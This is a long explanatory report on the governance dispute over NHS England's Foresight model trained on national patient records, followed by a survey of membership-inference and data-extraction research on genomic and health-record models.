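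This account is second-hand, from a group that calls HDR UK part of a "cartel". But the first two findings go against medConfidential's own complaint, which makes them easier to believe. According to the post, HDR UK insisted on the COVID-19 label, NHS England accepted HDR UK's word, and the ICO accepted NHS England's. If that is right, nobody outside the project ever tested whether its purpose fitted the label.

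medConfidential thinks the ICO was wrong about HDR UK's role and cites a line in the developers' later preprint that tells people who want the data to contact an HDR UK address first. That is weak evidence, because plenty of organisations run an enquiries desk for data they do not control. The board's power to approve or reject projects is a better argument, since a controller is whoever decides what the data are for.

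### Was it COVID-19 research?

The developers have a reasonable case that it was. Their data cover the pandemic and little else. Ellershaw's slides list two main tests: forecasting what happens to patients in the 30 days after a COVID-19 infection, and forecasting what happens to people over the whole of 2023. The second is meant to capture the pandemic's indirect effects. Patients missed appointments and hospitals postponed operations, and a model that could forecast only a few diseases would miss most of the resulting harm. According to the project summary, earlier pandemic models each answered one narrow question, such as the risk of death after admission to hospital.

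Chris Tomlinson, the lead researcher, told The Independent that besides COVID-19 outcomes, the team was testing how well the model generalised to other outcomes, such as death within a year and the onset of over 1,000 conditions. The slides give the number of diseases as about 1,500. If any illness that anybody in England developed in 2023 counts as an indirect effect of COVID-19, the restriction to COVID-19 purposes excludes almost nothing.

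The slides also list three project aims, only one of which mentions COVID-19. The other two are to show that the NHS can train AI on national data at scale, and to stimulate debate about how the NHS should use its data to improve care for all patients. Both are good aims, but they are much closer to what critics say the project was for than to what the direction allowed.

NIH would face the same difficulty if it trained a general model on genomes restricted to diabetes research. The developers' best answer is that the limit on the data also applied to the model. The agreement allowed them to use Foresight only for COVID-19 research, and NHS England lists work beyond COVID-19 as a future ambition. This answer addresses later uses of the model, but not the training itself if the main reason for training on 57 million people was to show that it could be done.

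The forecasts for infected patients look clearly within the direction's scope, the 2023 forecasts look arguable, and the general demonstration looks outside it. Because the project mixed these uses, it needed an independent decision before it started. Data protection law has its own rule on when a new purpose is compatible with the original one, but the direction set a narrower limit.

medConfidential says the launch publicity barely mentioned the COVID-19 restriction, and that NHS England's pages stressed it only after the complaint. The Independent did report the restriction. But most patients who heard about Foresight would have heard about predicting heart attacks. One of the Caldicott principles, which govern confidential patient information in the NHS, is that patients should face "no surprises". Where nobody has consented, that principle does much of the work consent would otherwise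 do, and it is difficult to argue that Foresight met it when the BMA itself was surprised.

### What opting out achieved

Patients in England can opt out in two ways. They can tell their surgery not to share their GP record for purposes other than their own care, or they can register a national data opt-out, which covers confidential information held across the NHS. ZME Science reports that Foresight excluded the GP records of people who had used the GP opt-out, but that this opt-out did not cover data from hospital visits, vaccinations or national registries. Someone who had opted out at their surgery, believing that this covered all their records, could still have had years of hospital history in the training data.

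The national opt-out did not apply. medConfidential accepts that NHS England could legitimately set it aside for pandemic work, so its objection depends on the disputed question of whether Foresight counted as COVID-19 research. If it did not, NHS England had no emergency reason to override people's choices and would have had to rely on the data being de-identified. medConfidential also thinks NHS England should not have decided alone whether to apply the opt-out, since researchers never learn who has opted out and could not have respected those wishes themselves.

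ZME Science adds that nobody can remove a person's record from the model after training. This is true of the existing weights, but a full training run took four days, so the model could be retrained fairly quickly without the people who have opted out. Because every copy of the weights is inside NHS England's own environment, NHS England could also confirm that the old version had been deleted. UK Biobank could not do so for a model stored on a thousand laptops. Confinement therefore helps patients who object, provided that somebody is willing to retrain the model.

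Stanciuc (2026), in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt out*, reports that the number of opt-outs rose by about 60,000 in four months, which is only about 0.1% of England's population. The minister blamed mistrust of Palantir, the American company that supplies the NHS's main data platform. The increase has no direct connection to Foresight, but it suggests that patients react to who handles their records, as UK Biobank's participants did.

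### De-identified, but still personal

Before the researchers saw the records, NHS England had replaced names, addresses, dates of birth and NHS numbers with a pseudonym. The developers generally called the data "de-identified", which is accurate. Some of the project's supporters overstated the protection, including Bryan Williams, chief scientific and medical officer of the British Heart Foundation, who spoke of "anonymous patient data", and the technology secretary, who called the data anonymised.

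medConfidential gives a good example of why the difference matters. The records omit a child's date of birth but keep the dates of the mother's maternity care. There are over 350 million ways to place three births in the period that the data cover, even with at least 300 days between one birth and the next. England has far fewer mothers than that, so a woman who had three children in those years would almost certainly be the only person with her combination of dates. A neighbour who knew the children's birthdays could pick her out, and the pseudonym would then lead to everything else in her record.

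NHS England does not seem to dispute the general point. Michael Chapman, its director of data access, told reporters that with rich health data it was very hard to be completely certain that "somebody couldn't be spotted". He said the secure environment kept the records away from anyone who might try to identify patients. medConfidential replies that this concedes the argument, because data that need a locked environment to protect people are personal data, and the law applies to them. According to medConfidential, the ICO and the preprint both agree that the records are personal data.

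It is also unclear whether the weights are personal data. By the rough calculation used earlier for Delphi-2M, Foresight's weights come to about 136 bits per person, enough to store five dated events out of an average of 140 or more. As with Delphi-2M, the model may therefore hold a few unusual histories, but not everyone's. medConfidential says the developers never worked out how to show that the weights contain no patient data. They can put off that test as long as the weights stay where they are.

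### The case for using everyone's records

The developers' main scientific argument is that Foresight's data include people whom other datasets miss. "AI models are only as good as the data on which they're trained", Tomlinson said in NIHR UCLH BRC's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*, and research often leaves out minority groups and people with rare diseases. A disease that affects one person in 100,000 would affect about 570 of 57 million people, but only about four of those in Delphi-2M's training data. UK Biobank also recruited nobody under 40. No consent-based cohort in Britain comes close to Foresight's coverage, and asking 57 million people individually for consent would produce a smaller and less representative group.

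Patients with rare diseases stand to gain most from training at this scale, but they are also the easiest to identify from their records. A patient with a one-in-100,000 disease, a known age and two dated operations is probably unique in the country. This privacy risk doesn't defeat the argument for scale, but it gives the patients with the best reason to want such a model built the best reason to want someone independent to check it first.

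medConfidential raises a more technical doubt. During the pandemic NHS England compiled a dataset with its best estimate of each patient's ethnicity, because ordinary NHS records are poor on this. According to medConfidential, that dataset is missing from the preprint's list of sources. If the developers did rely on the ordinary records, their checks of how well the model works for different ethnic groups would be less reliable than the publicity implied. They may have had a good reason, or the list may be incomplete.

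It is also unclear whether Foresight needed data from so many people. The developers planned to compare it with logistic regression on a "bag of words", which records the codes in a person's history but not their order. If Foresight predicts much better than this baseline, especially for rare diseases, the case for using national data becomes much stronger. If it is only slightly better, a sample would have been enough for most purposes. The team appears to have run at least some of its tests before the pause.

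### The August 2026 preprint

In August 2026 the developers and colleagues at HDR UK posted a preprint about the model, which they call Foresight-E. According to the passages that medConfidential reproduces, they had trained several versions, including one on the full training dataset. They had also generated predictions for direct and indirect COVID-19 outcomes and calculated overall performance measures. But they had not yet asked to export any of these results when NHS England paused their access, so the preprint contains no checked results showing how well the model works.

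medConfidential draws a harsh conclusion. If no results had left the environment, it argues, the launch publicity in 2025 had no basis, and the only alternative is that somebody took results out unchecked. This is fair to NHS England's case study, which states that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits for healthcare delivery". It is less fair to the press release, which mostly says what the model *could* do. The developers also had published evidence from the earlier version. A release from King's College London cites a paper on it in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Results from London hospitals are reasonable grounds for hope about a national model, though they are not evidence that it works.

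The pause has kept Foresight's accuracy scores from being released. Withholding them does not protect patients' privacy, because a score averaged over millions of people identifies nobody. The objection to releasing them is that researchers should not benefit from work they may not have had permission to do. That objection is serious, but withholding the scores denies the public information that would help them judge whether the project was worthwhile. NHS England could release the scores after the usual check without restarting any training.

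The preprint calls for "transparent governance, sustained public and professional engagement" and proper evaluation in clinics. medConfidential objects that it also proposes using such models in real time, before anyone outside the team has been able to assess this one. The group would prefer researchers to test models inside the secure environment and take out only what they learn, such as which patients benefit from a drug. That would suit research findings but not a tool meant to give each patient a forecast, because a doctor would need the model itself or a way to query it.

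### Where the project stands in December 2026

Foresight is still paused, and its weights remain inside NHS England's environment. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), written after the preprint appeared, says HDR UK has not submitted the project for approval. Other projects from the same consortium went to the Advisory Group for Data, and most needed changes. The Advisory Group also said applicants should be open about any models they create. medConfidential asks why HDR UK did not put Foresight through the same process if it was confident about the answer. HDR UK may have been waiting for the ICO or expecting a refusal.

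The rules on the GP data have changed since the pause, but the change doesn't help Foresight. *Pandemic data to be accessed for non-Covid related research* (Digital Health News, November 2025) reported that the government planned to open the pandemic collection to other research. Doctors' representatives warned that this could damage trust. The health secretary issued the new directions in February 2026. NHS England's *GP Data for Consented Research service* describes them as a new purpose for data it already collects. Approved studies can now receive the GP records of patients who explicitly agreed, or of patients who lack the capacity to consent if someone consulted on their behalf believes they would have wanted to take part.

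medConfidential says the government has torn up the "pandemic only" promise. For people who never joined a study, it has not. Joan signed a form that let UK Biobank use her medical records, so her GP data could go there if UK Biobank meets the conditions. Her neighbour, who signed nothing, is in Foresight's training data but outside the new directions. To train a model like Foresight for general use, the government would need either the agreement of tens of millions of people or a further direction that does without it.

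## Attacks on models trained on human genomes

Foresight's developers could delay showing what their weights contain because the weights never left NHS England's platform, but a lab that wants to publish a genomic model has to show this before release. Geneticists first faced this problem in 2008 with tables of averages, and the attacks on today's models use much the same statistics.

### Finding one person in an average

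*Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) showed that an average over hundreds of people's DNA can reveal whether a particular person is among them. Researchers who ran genome-wide association studies used to publish how common each variant was among people with a disease and among people without it, because they assumed that averaging hid every individual. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues were mainly trying to solve a forensic problem, which was how to tell whether a suspect had contributed to DNA that many people had left on the same surface.

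Suppose a study pools genetic data from 100 people, including Joan. At one position in the genome, 30% of the DNA copies in the general population carry a certain variant, and Joan has it on both of her copies. Her presence raises the pool's expected frequency from 30% to 30.7%. That shift is too small to detect, because chance alone moves the figure for 100 people by about three percentage points. But Joan shifts the pool slightly towards her own DNA at every position, while chance shifts it in either direction. Over hundreds of thousands of positions, her small shifts add up and the chance shifts largely cancel.

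Let $y_j$ be the person's own frequency at position $j$ (0, 0.5 or 1), $r_j$ the frequency in a reference population and $q_j$ the frequency in the pool. Homer and colleagues measured

$$D_j=|y_j-r_j|-|y_j-q_j|$$

which is positive when the person is closer to the pool than to the reference population. Over $s$ positions, the test statistic is the average of $D_j$ divided by its standard error:

$$T=\frac{\bar D}{\text{SD}(D)/\sqrt{s}}$$

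For someone outside the pool, $T$ should be near zero. For a member it should be large.

Homer and colleagues tested this on real DNA, which they mixed in known proportions and ran through genotyping chips. In mixtures of more than 40 people, they identified every contributor with no false positives, even when each had supplied only about 0.2% of the DNA. In two-person mixtures, they could also use a parent's genotype to detect a son's or daughter's DNA.

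For medical research, this meant that anyone with a copy of Joan's genotype could check whether she was in the group with the disease. NIH (2008) says it removed its public files of summary statistics on 25 August, four days before the paper's publication date. The Wellcome Trust also restricted access.

Other geneticists soon found that the test was less reliable than it had seemed. Homer and colleagues had not tried it on people who were in neither the pool nor the reference group. Braun, Rowe and colleagues (2009), in *Needles in the Haystack*, did so with genotypes from a breast cancer study. They set aside 200 women and used the remaining patients and controls as the two groups. At a threshold that should have produced 5% false positives, the test wrongly placed 138 of the 200 women (69%) in one group or the other. It also misplaced all 90 Yoruban people they tested against groups of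 women of European descent. The formula for $T$ assumes that variants are independent and that everyone comes from the same population. But people inherit neighbouring variants together, and with nearly half a million variants even a slight mismatch in ancestry produces a very large $T$. The values of $T$ for members and non-members were still clearly different, so a better-calibrated test could work.

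Visscher and Hill (2009), in *The Limits of Individual Identification from Sample Allele Frequencies*, worked out how well. For a pool of $N$ people and $s$ independent variants, and with accurate population frequencies, the attacker needs roughly

$$\frac{s}{N}\approx(z_\alpha+z_{1-\beta})^2$$

where the two $z$ values are the normal-curve cut-offs for the false-positive rate $\alpha$ and the detection rate $1-\beta$. Detecting 80% of members at a 5% false-positive rate takes a ratio of about 6. Since the human genome has only about 50,000 independent common variants, the limit is a pool of some 8,000 people, about the size of the diabetes study imagined earlier. For the whole of UK Biobank the ratio is 0.1, and by the same formula an attacker would detect about 9% of members while wrongly flagging 5% of everyone else, which is close to useless. A table covering 500 patients with one rare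 disease is a different matter.

Ten years later NIH reopened most of these files. NIH's *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers* (2018) explains that the agency had concluded that open access carried a low risk to privacy, and that sensitive studies, such as those of isolated populations or stigmatised traits, would have extra protection. NIH's *Access to Genomic Summary Results* adds that the agency knew of no case in which anyone had matched a person to a study this way, except in research meant to prove it was possible. This is moderately reassuring, although a private attacker would have had no reason to announce a success.

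### Yes-or-no answers can be enough

Visscher and Hill's limit applies to common variants. Rare variants reveal much more, and an attacker needs far less information than a table of frequencies to exploit them.

A genomic beacon is a web service that answers only yes or no when asked whether anyone in a collection has a particular DNA letter, such as an A, at a given position. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH) promoted beacons to help researchers find out which collections were worth applying to, and judged the risk to participants acceptably low. Shringarpure and Bustamante (2015), in *Privacy Risks from Genomic Data-Sharing Beacons*, found that a series of these answers can reveal whether a person is in the collection.

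If a variant has frequency $f$, the chance that none of $N$ people carries it is $(1-f)^{2N}$, because each person has two copies of the genome. For a variant found on one copy in 10,000 and a beacon with 1,000 people, that chance is about 82%. If Joan carries the variant but isn't in the beacon, the answer will be yes only about 18% of the time. If she is in the beacon, the answer will almost certainly be yes. A single yes is therefore about 5.5 times as likely if she is a member, and three yeses on independent variants are about 170 times as likely.

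A likelihood-ratio test adds up this evidence. With $x_i=1$ for a yes to question $i$ and $x_i=0$ for a no,

$$\log\Lambda=\sum_i\left[x_i\log\frac{P(\text{yes}_i\mid\text{in})}{P(\text{yes}_i\mid\text{out})}+(1-x_i)\log\frac{P(\text{no}_i\mid\text{in})}{P(\text{no}_i\mid\text{out})}\right]$$

A large total suggests that Joan's data is in the dataset. An answer of "no" for a variant she carries is strong evidence that it isn't, and would be proof if sequencing never made mistakes.

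Shringarpure and Bustamante assumed an attacker who doesn't know which variants are rare, so that only the number of yes answers matters. Such an attacker could detect a member of a 1,000-person beacon with 5,000 questions. With 1,000 questions, they detected a member of the Personal Genome Project in a beacon that was already running. In *Addressing Beacon re-identification attacks*, Raisaro, Tramèr and colleagues let the attacker look up variant frequencies in public databases and ask about the rarest variants first. On a test beacon of about 250 Europeans, this attacker needed only three questions to identify every member they tried, at a 5% false-positive rate. An attacker who mistakenly used East Asian frequencies needed 36 questions.

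Raisaro and colleagues also showed how a beacon could stop their attack by answering yes only when at least two people in it carry the variant. In their experiment this prevented all re-identification, but it also hid about 40% of the variants, the rare ones that researchers most want to look up. Beacon operators still face the risk, which *The Portuguese Beacon* (2026) attributes to the lack of any limit on the number of questions.

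### Membership inference on a trained model

The simplest membership inference attack on a genomic language model uses the model's loss on a sequence, which is low when the model gives the correct letters a high probability. Training lowers the loss on the training records, so it is usually lower for them than for similar records that weren't in the training data. The attacker computes the loss on a person's sequence and guesses that the person was in the training data if the loss is below some threshold.

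This works badly because sequences differ in difficulty. A repetitive stretch of DNA that nearly everyone shares will have a low loss whether or not Joan's copy was in the training data, while a stretch with rare variants may have a high loss even if her copy was. The attacker needs to know what loss to expect on the same sequence from a model that was not trained on it.

An attacker can use shadow models to estimate how training on a record changes a model's loss. The attacker collects data similar to the real training data and trains several models of the same kind on different subsets. Because the attacker chose the subsets, they know which records each shadow model was trained on, and can compare the loss on a record between models that were trained on it and models that weren't.

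The likelihood-ratio attack, which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2022, does this separately for each record. The attacker trains some shadow models with Joan's sequence and some without it, records the loss on her sequence in each case and fits a bell curve to each set of losses. If the real model has loss $\ell$ on her sequence, the ratio is

$$\Lambda=\frac{\mathcal N(\ell;\,\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal N(\ell;\,\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

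where $\mathcal N(\ell;\mu,\sigma^2)$ is the height at $\ell$ of a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. (The published attack uses a rescaled measure of the model's confidence, which fits a bell curve better than the raw loss.) This is the same test as the one for beacons, with a loss in place of a string of yeses and noes.

Suppose shadow models trained without an unusual stretch of Joan's DNA have an average loss of 1.30 on it, and those trained with it average 1.20, both with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the real model's loss is 1.21, then $\Lambda=e^{1.6}$, or about 5, which is fair evidence that she was in the training data. For a common stretch, the averages might be 0.80 and 0.79, with the same standard deviation. If the real model's loss on it is 0.79, $\Lambda$ is only 1.02, which is almost no evidence, yet a simple loss threshold would flag this stretch first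 because 0.79 is much lower than 1.21.

Nemecek and colleagues note that the likelihood-ratio attack finds roughly ten times as many members as earlier attacks when very few false positives are allowed. The attack requires training a set of shadow models, which is easy for a model with a few million parameters but takes a very large amount of compute for one with billions.

### Why a few confident hits matter more than average accuracy

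People often judge such attacks by how often they are right overall, which can be quite misleading. The chance that a flagged person really is a member depends on three numbers: the share of members that the attack flags (the true-positive rate, TPR), the share of non-members that it wrongly flags (the false-positive rate, FPR) and the share of candidates who are members to begin with, $\pi$. By Bayes' theorem,

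$$P(\text{member}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

An attack might flag 1% of cohort members and 0.1% of non-members. If the attacker tries it on all 67 million people in the UK, half a million of whom (0.75%) are in the cohort, it will flag 5,000 members and 66,500 non-members, so only about 7% of the people flagged took part. If the attacker instead tries it on a patients' group and knows that about half of the people in the group joined the study, anyone flagged is about 91% likely to be a participant. The attack multiplies the odds of membership by ten in both cases, but the odds start much higher in the patients' group.

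The table compares this attack with one that is right more often but never confident.

| | Cautious attack | Indiscriminate attack |
|---|---|---|
| Members flagged | 1% | 55% |
| Non-members flagged | 0.1% | 45% |
| Overall accuracy when half are members | 50.45% | 55% |
| Chance that a flag is right when half are members | 91% | 55% |
| Chance that a flag is right when 0.75% are members | 7% | 0.9% |

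Of the two attacks, only the cautious one gives an attacker a reason to act, and it does so for particular people, probably those with unusual records. Yet its overall accuracy is close to chance, so a custodian who relied on that figure would pass the model as safe. Researchers who test a model should therefore report how many members they can find at a false-positive rate of 0.1% or lower. The usual summary, the AUC, is the chance that the attack ranks a member above a non-member. It averages over all thresholds, including those useless to an attacker.

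Base rates protect participants in a large cohort fairly well against someone who searches the whole population for members, but much less against an ex-husband or employer who already suspects that a particular person took part.

### Planted sequences in small training sets

Nemecek and colleagues ran the broadest set of tests on genomic language models. They tested three published models, DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and Evo, and a small one they built for comparison, SimpleDNALM. They trained each model on 1,000 sequences of 256 letters, kept 200 sequences for testing, and repeated this with three random seeds on four sources of data: random letters, the bacterium *E. coli*, yeast, and gene-control regions from a standard benchmark. None of the data came from a human cohort. They kept the training sets small to imitate a lab that fine-tunes a model on a few patients.

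They also inserted 100 "canaries", random 64-letter sequences with no biological meaning, into each training set. A quarter of these appeared once, and the others 5, 10 or 20 times. A model that can later complete a canary from its first letters must have memorised it, because the rest of a random sequence can't be inferred from its start.

Nemecek and colleagues measured how many canaries they could extract, how well a likelihood-ratio attack distinguished training sequences from test sequences, and the models' perplexity. Perplexity is the effective number of letters the model is choosing between, so a random guess among four letters has a perplexity of 4, and memorised sequences should have a lower one. They rescaled the three results to run from 0 to 1 and took the highest as the model's risk score, reasoning that an attacker will use whichever method works.

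| Model | Parameters | Canaries extracted | Test perplexity ÷ canary perplexity | Membership AUC | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleDNALM | 12.9 million | 8–12% (one copy) to 88–100% (20 copies) | 1.00–1.02 | 0.72–0.76 | 0.55 |
| DNABERT-2 | 117 million | 12–15%, regardless of copies | 1.51–1.61 | 0.71–0.74 | 0.48 |
| HyenaDNA | 14.2 million | 18–40% at 20 copies | 0.53–0.96 | 0.73–0.74 | 0.49 |
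| Evo | 7 billion | 100% on real DNA, 63–69% on random letters | 1.29–1.53 | 0.70–0.79 | 1.00 |

The result for Evo is the most worrying. Nemecek and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model with LoRA, which uses less compute than full retraining because it freezes the original weights and trains only an add-on. Despite the add-on's small size, they recovered every canary on real DNA, including those that had appeared only once.

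There are reasons to be careful with these numbers. Twenty-five canaries at each of four repetition levels come to 900 inserted copies, nearly as many as the 1,000 genuine sequences, a proportion that would never occur in a real cohort. HyenaDNA had a perplexity between 15 and 36 on the test data, which is far worse than guessing. Its fine-tuning seems to have gone wrong, so its low extraction rate is no evidence that the design is safe.

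The SimpleDNALM result is also puzzling. Its average perplexity on the canaries was about 3.9, barely better than guessing. If it had learned nearly all the canaries with 20 copies, those alone should have brought the average well below that. Nemecek and colleagues suggest that memorisation can show up in what a model generates without lowering its loss. This explanation is hard to accept, because a search for the most probable continuation can only find a canary if the model assigns it a high probability. The discrepancy matters because SimpleDNALM is their clearest evidence that repetition drives memorisation in genomic models as it does in ordinary language models. The general claim is still plausible, since others have often found this effect in text.

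The membership results are more consistent, with an AUC between 0.70 and 0.79 for every model and dataset. Nemecek and colleagues did not report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate in their main results. With only 200 test sequences, one mistake is 0.5%, so they could not have measured a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If the scores of members and non-members followed bell curves of equal width, an attack with an AUC of 0.74 would find about 1.5% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, roughly the same as the cautious attack in the earlier table.

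However, that figure is for a single fragment of 256 letters. An attacker who has Joan's genome can test many fragments and add up the evidence, as Homer and colleagues did with single positions. Under the same assumptions, 25 independent fragments would raise the detection rate from 1.5% to about 93%. Most fragments of human DNA would be useless for this because they are identical in nearly everyone, so the attacker would need ones that contain Joan's rarer variants. Even so, an attacker could detect that someone's whole genome was in the training data when the AUC per fragment is modest.

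### An attack on models trained on real people's variants

In *Biologically-Informed Hybrid Membership Inference Attacks on Generative Genomic Models*, Belfiore, Passerat-Palmbach and Usynin (2025) trained two models on the chromosome 22 variants of 2,504 people from the public 1000 Genomes Project. They wrote each person's variants as text so that the models could learn to predict the next variant. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and trained a version of MinGPT with about 12 million parameters from scratch. They aimed to generate synthetic genetic data that researchers could share freely.

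An ordinary membership attack uses only measures such as the model's loss and confidence on a person's data. Belfiore and colleagues also prompted the model with one of the person's variants, let it generate a complete profile, and measured features of that profile, such as the share of insertions and deletions. They then trained standard classifiers on both kinds of evidence to distinguish people in the training data from people they had held out.

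The hybrid attack generally did better than the ordinary one, especially on models trained without differential privacy. Belfiore and colleagues present the scores in bar charts and describe them only in general terms. The results varied considerably between runs, and the attack did better on small groups of targets than on large ones. The researchers measured success with AUC, accuracy and similar averages, so it is unclear how many people an attacker could identify with confidence.

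About 95% of the variants GPT-2 generated had appeared in its training data, against almost none for MinGPT. The researchers call this memorisation and conclude that smaller models are naturally more private. The result only weakly supports that conclusion, because most variants in a person's genome are also carried by many other people, so a good generator should mostly produce variants from its training data. MinGPT produced hardly any, and sometimes placed variants on the wrong chromosome, which suggests that it had not learned the data properly. GPT-2 gave nearly every synthetic person the same set of variants, which is poor synthetic data but hardly a copy of any one participant. To show that a model exposes a person, researchers would need to find that person's *combination* of variants in the output.

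### Extracting sequences from a pre-trained model

In these two studies, the researchers trained or fine-tuned the models themselves. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models*, attacked the released 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 without training it further. Its developers had pre-trained it (trained it initially on broad data) on a public collection of more than 8.8 trillion DNA letters from all forms of life. Because both the model and the collection are public, the researchers could check whether the model's output appeared in its training data.

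The attack targeted sequences from bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and from plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria exchange. A sample of these was split in half, with one half used for prompts and the other kept for checking. Evo 2 generated 30 continuations of 5,000 letters for each prompt, which was 300 or 500 letters long. The attack assumes that a model will keep repeating a sequence it has memorised, but will otherwise produce a different continuation each time. It therefore picks out groups of at least eight continuations that are at least 99% identical over at least 70% of their length. This requires access only to the model's output, not to its weights or probabilities.

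Over 304 runs they aimed for more than 2.7 million continuations, and found 888 such groups. They then applied stricter and stricter checks.

| Check | Groups remaining |
|---|---|
| Outputs agree with one another | 888 |
| At least 500 letters match a training sequence | 85 (9.57%) |
| Output matches only one record and isn't repetitive | 22 |
| No near-identical relative (99%) among the prompt sequences | 11 |
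| No close relative (98%) among the prompt sequences | 4 |

The longest matches covered the full 5,000 letters. The last two checks are needed because related viruses share long stretches of DNA, so a model may reproduce a sequence it learned from dozens of relatives rather than from the record in question. The four groups that passed every check came from only two places in the data, one in a phage and one in a plasmid. In a smaller test on messenger RNA, which cells copy from their genes, Mao and colleagues found one match of 531 letters that passed the complexity and uniqueness checks.

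A genomic model can therefore reproduce long stretches of its pre-training data for someone who sees only its output, but on this evidence it rarely does. Across the same 17 sets of prompts, the share of groups with a match rose from 3% with 150-letter prompts to 15% with 300 letters and 24% with 500. Selecting the outputs in which the model was most confident, which helps with ordinary language models, did not work at all because nearly all of these outputs were repetitive strings.

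Using the attack on human data would require a new definition of success. All humans share over 99% of their DNA, so an output that is 99% identical to Joan's sequence is also 99% identical to almost everyone else's. A model could generate 5,000 letters of realistic human DNA without revealing anything about a participant. The privacy risk is in the few positions where Joan differs from most people, and training on many genomes puts less pressure on a model to get these right than the letters everyone shares.

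### Pre-training, fine-tuning and the size of the cohort

A participant's risk depends heavily on whether their data was used in pre-training or fine-tuning. Pre-training collections are so large that a model usually has little chance to learn any single record. Nemecek and colleagues cite tests on ordinary language models of up to 12 billion parameters, in which membership attacks barely beat guessing on pre-training data but still worked after fine-tuning on small, specialised datasets. Mao and colleagues' low yield fits this pattern. Also, the human DNA used to train a general genomic model is usually a reference genome, so extracting it would harm no cohort participant.

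Fine-tuning, by contrast, uses data from actual patients. The data may come from only a few hundred people, and the model trains on each record many times. The risk is greatest when a lab fine-tunes a model such as Evo on 500 people with a rare disease, especially if it then publishes the result as a small add-on file that looks harmless.

Models trained from scratch on an entire biobank fall between Nemecek and colleagues' experiments and Evo 2 in the amount of training data. HELICS learned from 417,000 people, while the experiments used 1,000 sequences and Evo 2 used trillions of letters. Nemecek and colleagues list biobank-scale training as an open question and say that the risk could shrink, persist or grow. Training on more people should reduce the risk for most participants. It will probably help less for someone who carries variants that nobody else in the cohort has, for the same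 reason that rare variants revealed whose data was in beacons.

Planted sequences make this harder to judge. A random canary resembles nothing else in the training data, so a model can predict it only by memorising it. A stretch of human DNA with a very rare variant is mostly shared with other people, so the model needs to memorise only one unusual letter. Siblings who both join a cohort also contribute many of the same rare stretches twice. If repetition increases memorisation, people who enrolled with relatives may be more exposed than those who enrolled alone. A test with real participants' sequences, held-out people from the same population and a few thousand non-members would resolve much of this uncertainty, and a custodian such as UK Biobank is well placed to run one.

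### What the attacker needs, and what they gain

The usual objection to membership attacks is that the attacker must already have the target's genome. In 2015, GA4GH's *Beacon project mitigates privacy risks while maximizing value of responsible data sharing* called this a "currently exceptional scenario". *Federated discovery and sharing of genomic data using Beacons* adds that anyone who has the genome has arguably already committed a worse breach. The objection is mostly right for a general cohort.

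This argument is much less convincing for a model trained only on people with one diagnosis, because the attacker learns something the genome alone would not reveal. A genome can indicate a raised risk of schizophrenia but not whether a doctor diagnosed it, and it is even less informative about whether someone has HIV. The information could also be worth money. Dusheck (2015), writing about the beacon attack for Stanford, pointed out that the US law against genetic discrimination covers health insurance but not life, disability or long-term care insurance.

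It is also less unusual to have someone's genome than it was in 2015, and an attacker may not need the target's own. A genealogy database that covers about 2% of a population can link nearly anyone in that population to a third cousin or closer relative, according to research that Nemecek and colleagues cite. A parent's or sibling's genome gives a weaker signal than the target's own, but Homer and colleagues showed that it can be enough. The signal from relatives also makes the attacks less precise. An attacker who concludes that Joan was in a psychiatric cohort may have detected her brother instead, and Braun and colleagues found no clear way to set a threshold that separates members from their relatives. A false conclusion could harm Joan as much as a true one, and she could not have prevented it by refusing to take part.

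Extraction doesn't require the target's genome, since an attacker could take prompts from the public reference sequence. The attacker would then have to recognise the output as a real person's DNA and, because it would have no name attached, trace its owner, for instance through a genealogy site. Belfiore and colleagues cite estimates that as few as 30 to 80 variants can single out an individual, so the output wouldn't have to be long, though variants that sit close together and are inherited as a block do less to identify someone. The attack would take a lot of work and might not succeed. In April 2026, it would have been easier to buy participants' data on Xianyu.

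How hard an attack is today is a poor guide to how hard it will be later, which matters because people can't change their genomes. Within two years, the number of queries needed to attack a beacon fell from thousands to a handful, though the later attack was on a smaller beacon. Operators could respond by changing how their beacons answered, and NIH could take its tables offline, but neither remedy works once other people have downloaded a model's weights. A lab that attacks its own model before release and finds nothing has established only a lower limit on what the model may leak, so it should leave a generous margin for attackers who will have the same weights and better methods.

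## Memorisation in models trained on health records and scans, and the defences against it

Memorisation of a planted DNA sequence is easy to detect, because a model can complete random letters only if it has memorised them. It is harder to detect in medical histories, because a good model should complete many of them correctly without having memorised any patient's record. If a model is given Joan's record up to her diabetes diagnosis and correctly predicts a heart attack, it may have memorised her record, or it may only have learned that diabetes damages the heart. Tests of health models have to distinguish between the two. So far, models of coded records seem to leak little patient information on average, while language models trained on doctors' notes can leak a lot.

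### Telling memorisation from medical knowledge

In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025), Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues ran six tests on EHRMamba2, a model that generates sequences of medical codes. The model was trained on MIMIC-IV, a de-identified research dataset from a Boston hospital, so they could compare its output with the real records. They prompted it with a patient's age, or with the first 10, 20 or 50 codes of the record, after removing any code that revealed the sensitive diagnosis they were testing for. From age alone, the model predicted infectious diseases with an AUC of 0.55, close to chance, and with 50 codes the AUC rose to 0.74.

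That rise doesn't show memorisation, because 50 codes also contain more medical evidence. One prompt included a very low count of a type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV in over 30% of its continuations. A doctor might have suspected HIV from the same count. Another prompt contained little except that a 48-year-old with a history of falls had visited the emergency department and gone home. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations, which is harder to explain from the prompt.

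To investigate such cases, Tonekaboni and colleagues changed only the patient's age in the prompt. If a small change in age makes a prediction collapse, the model has probably tied that prediction to one person. In the two examples they discuss, hepatitis C and alcohol abuse, the prediction stayed much the same at nearby ages, which suggests a general pattern. The test is easy to run, but it could miss memorisation in a model that identifies a patient by the order of their diagnoses, regardless of age.

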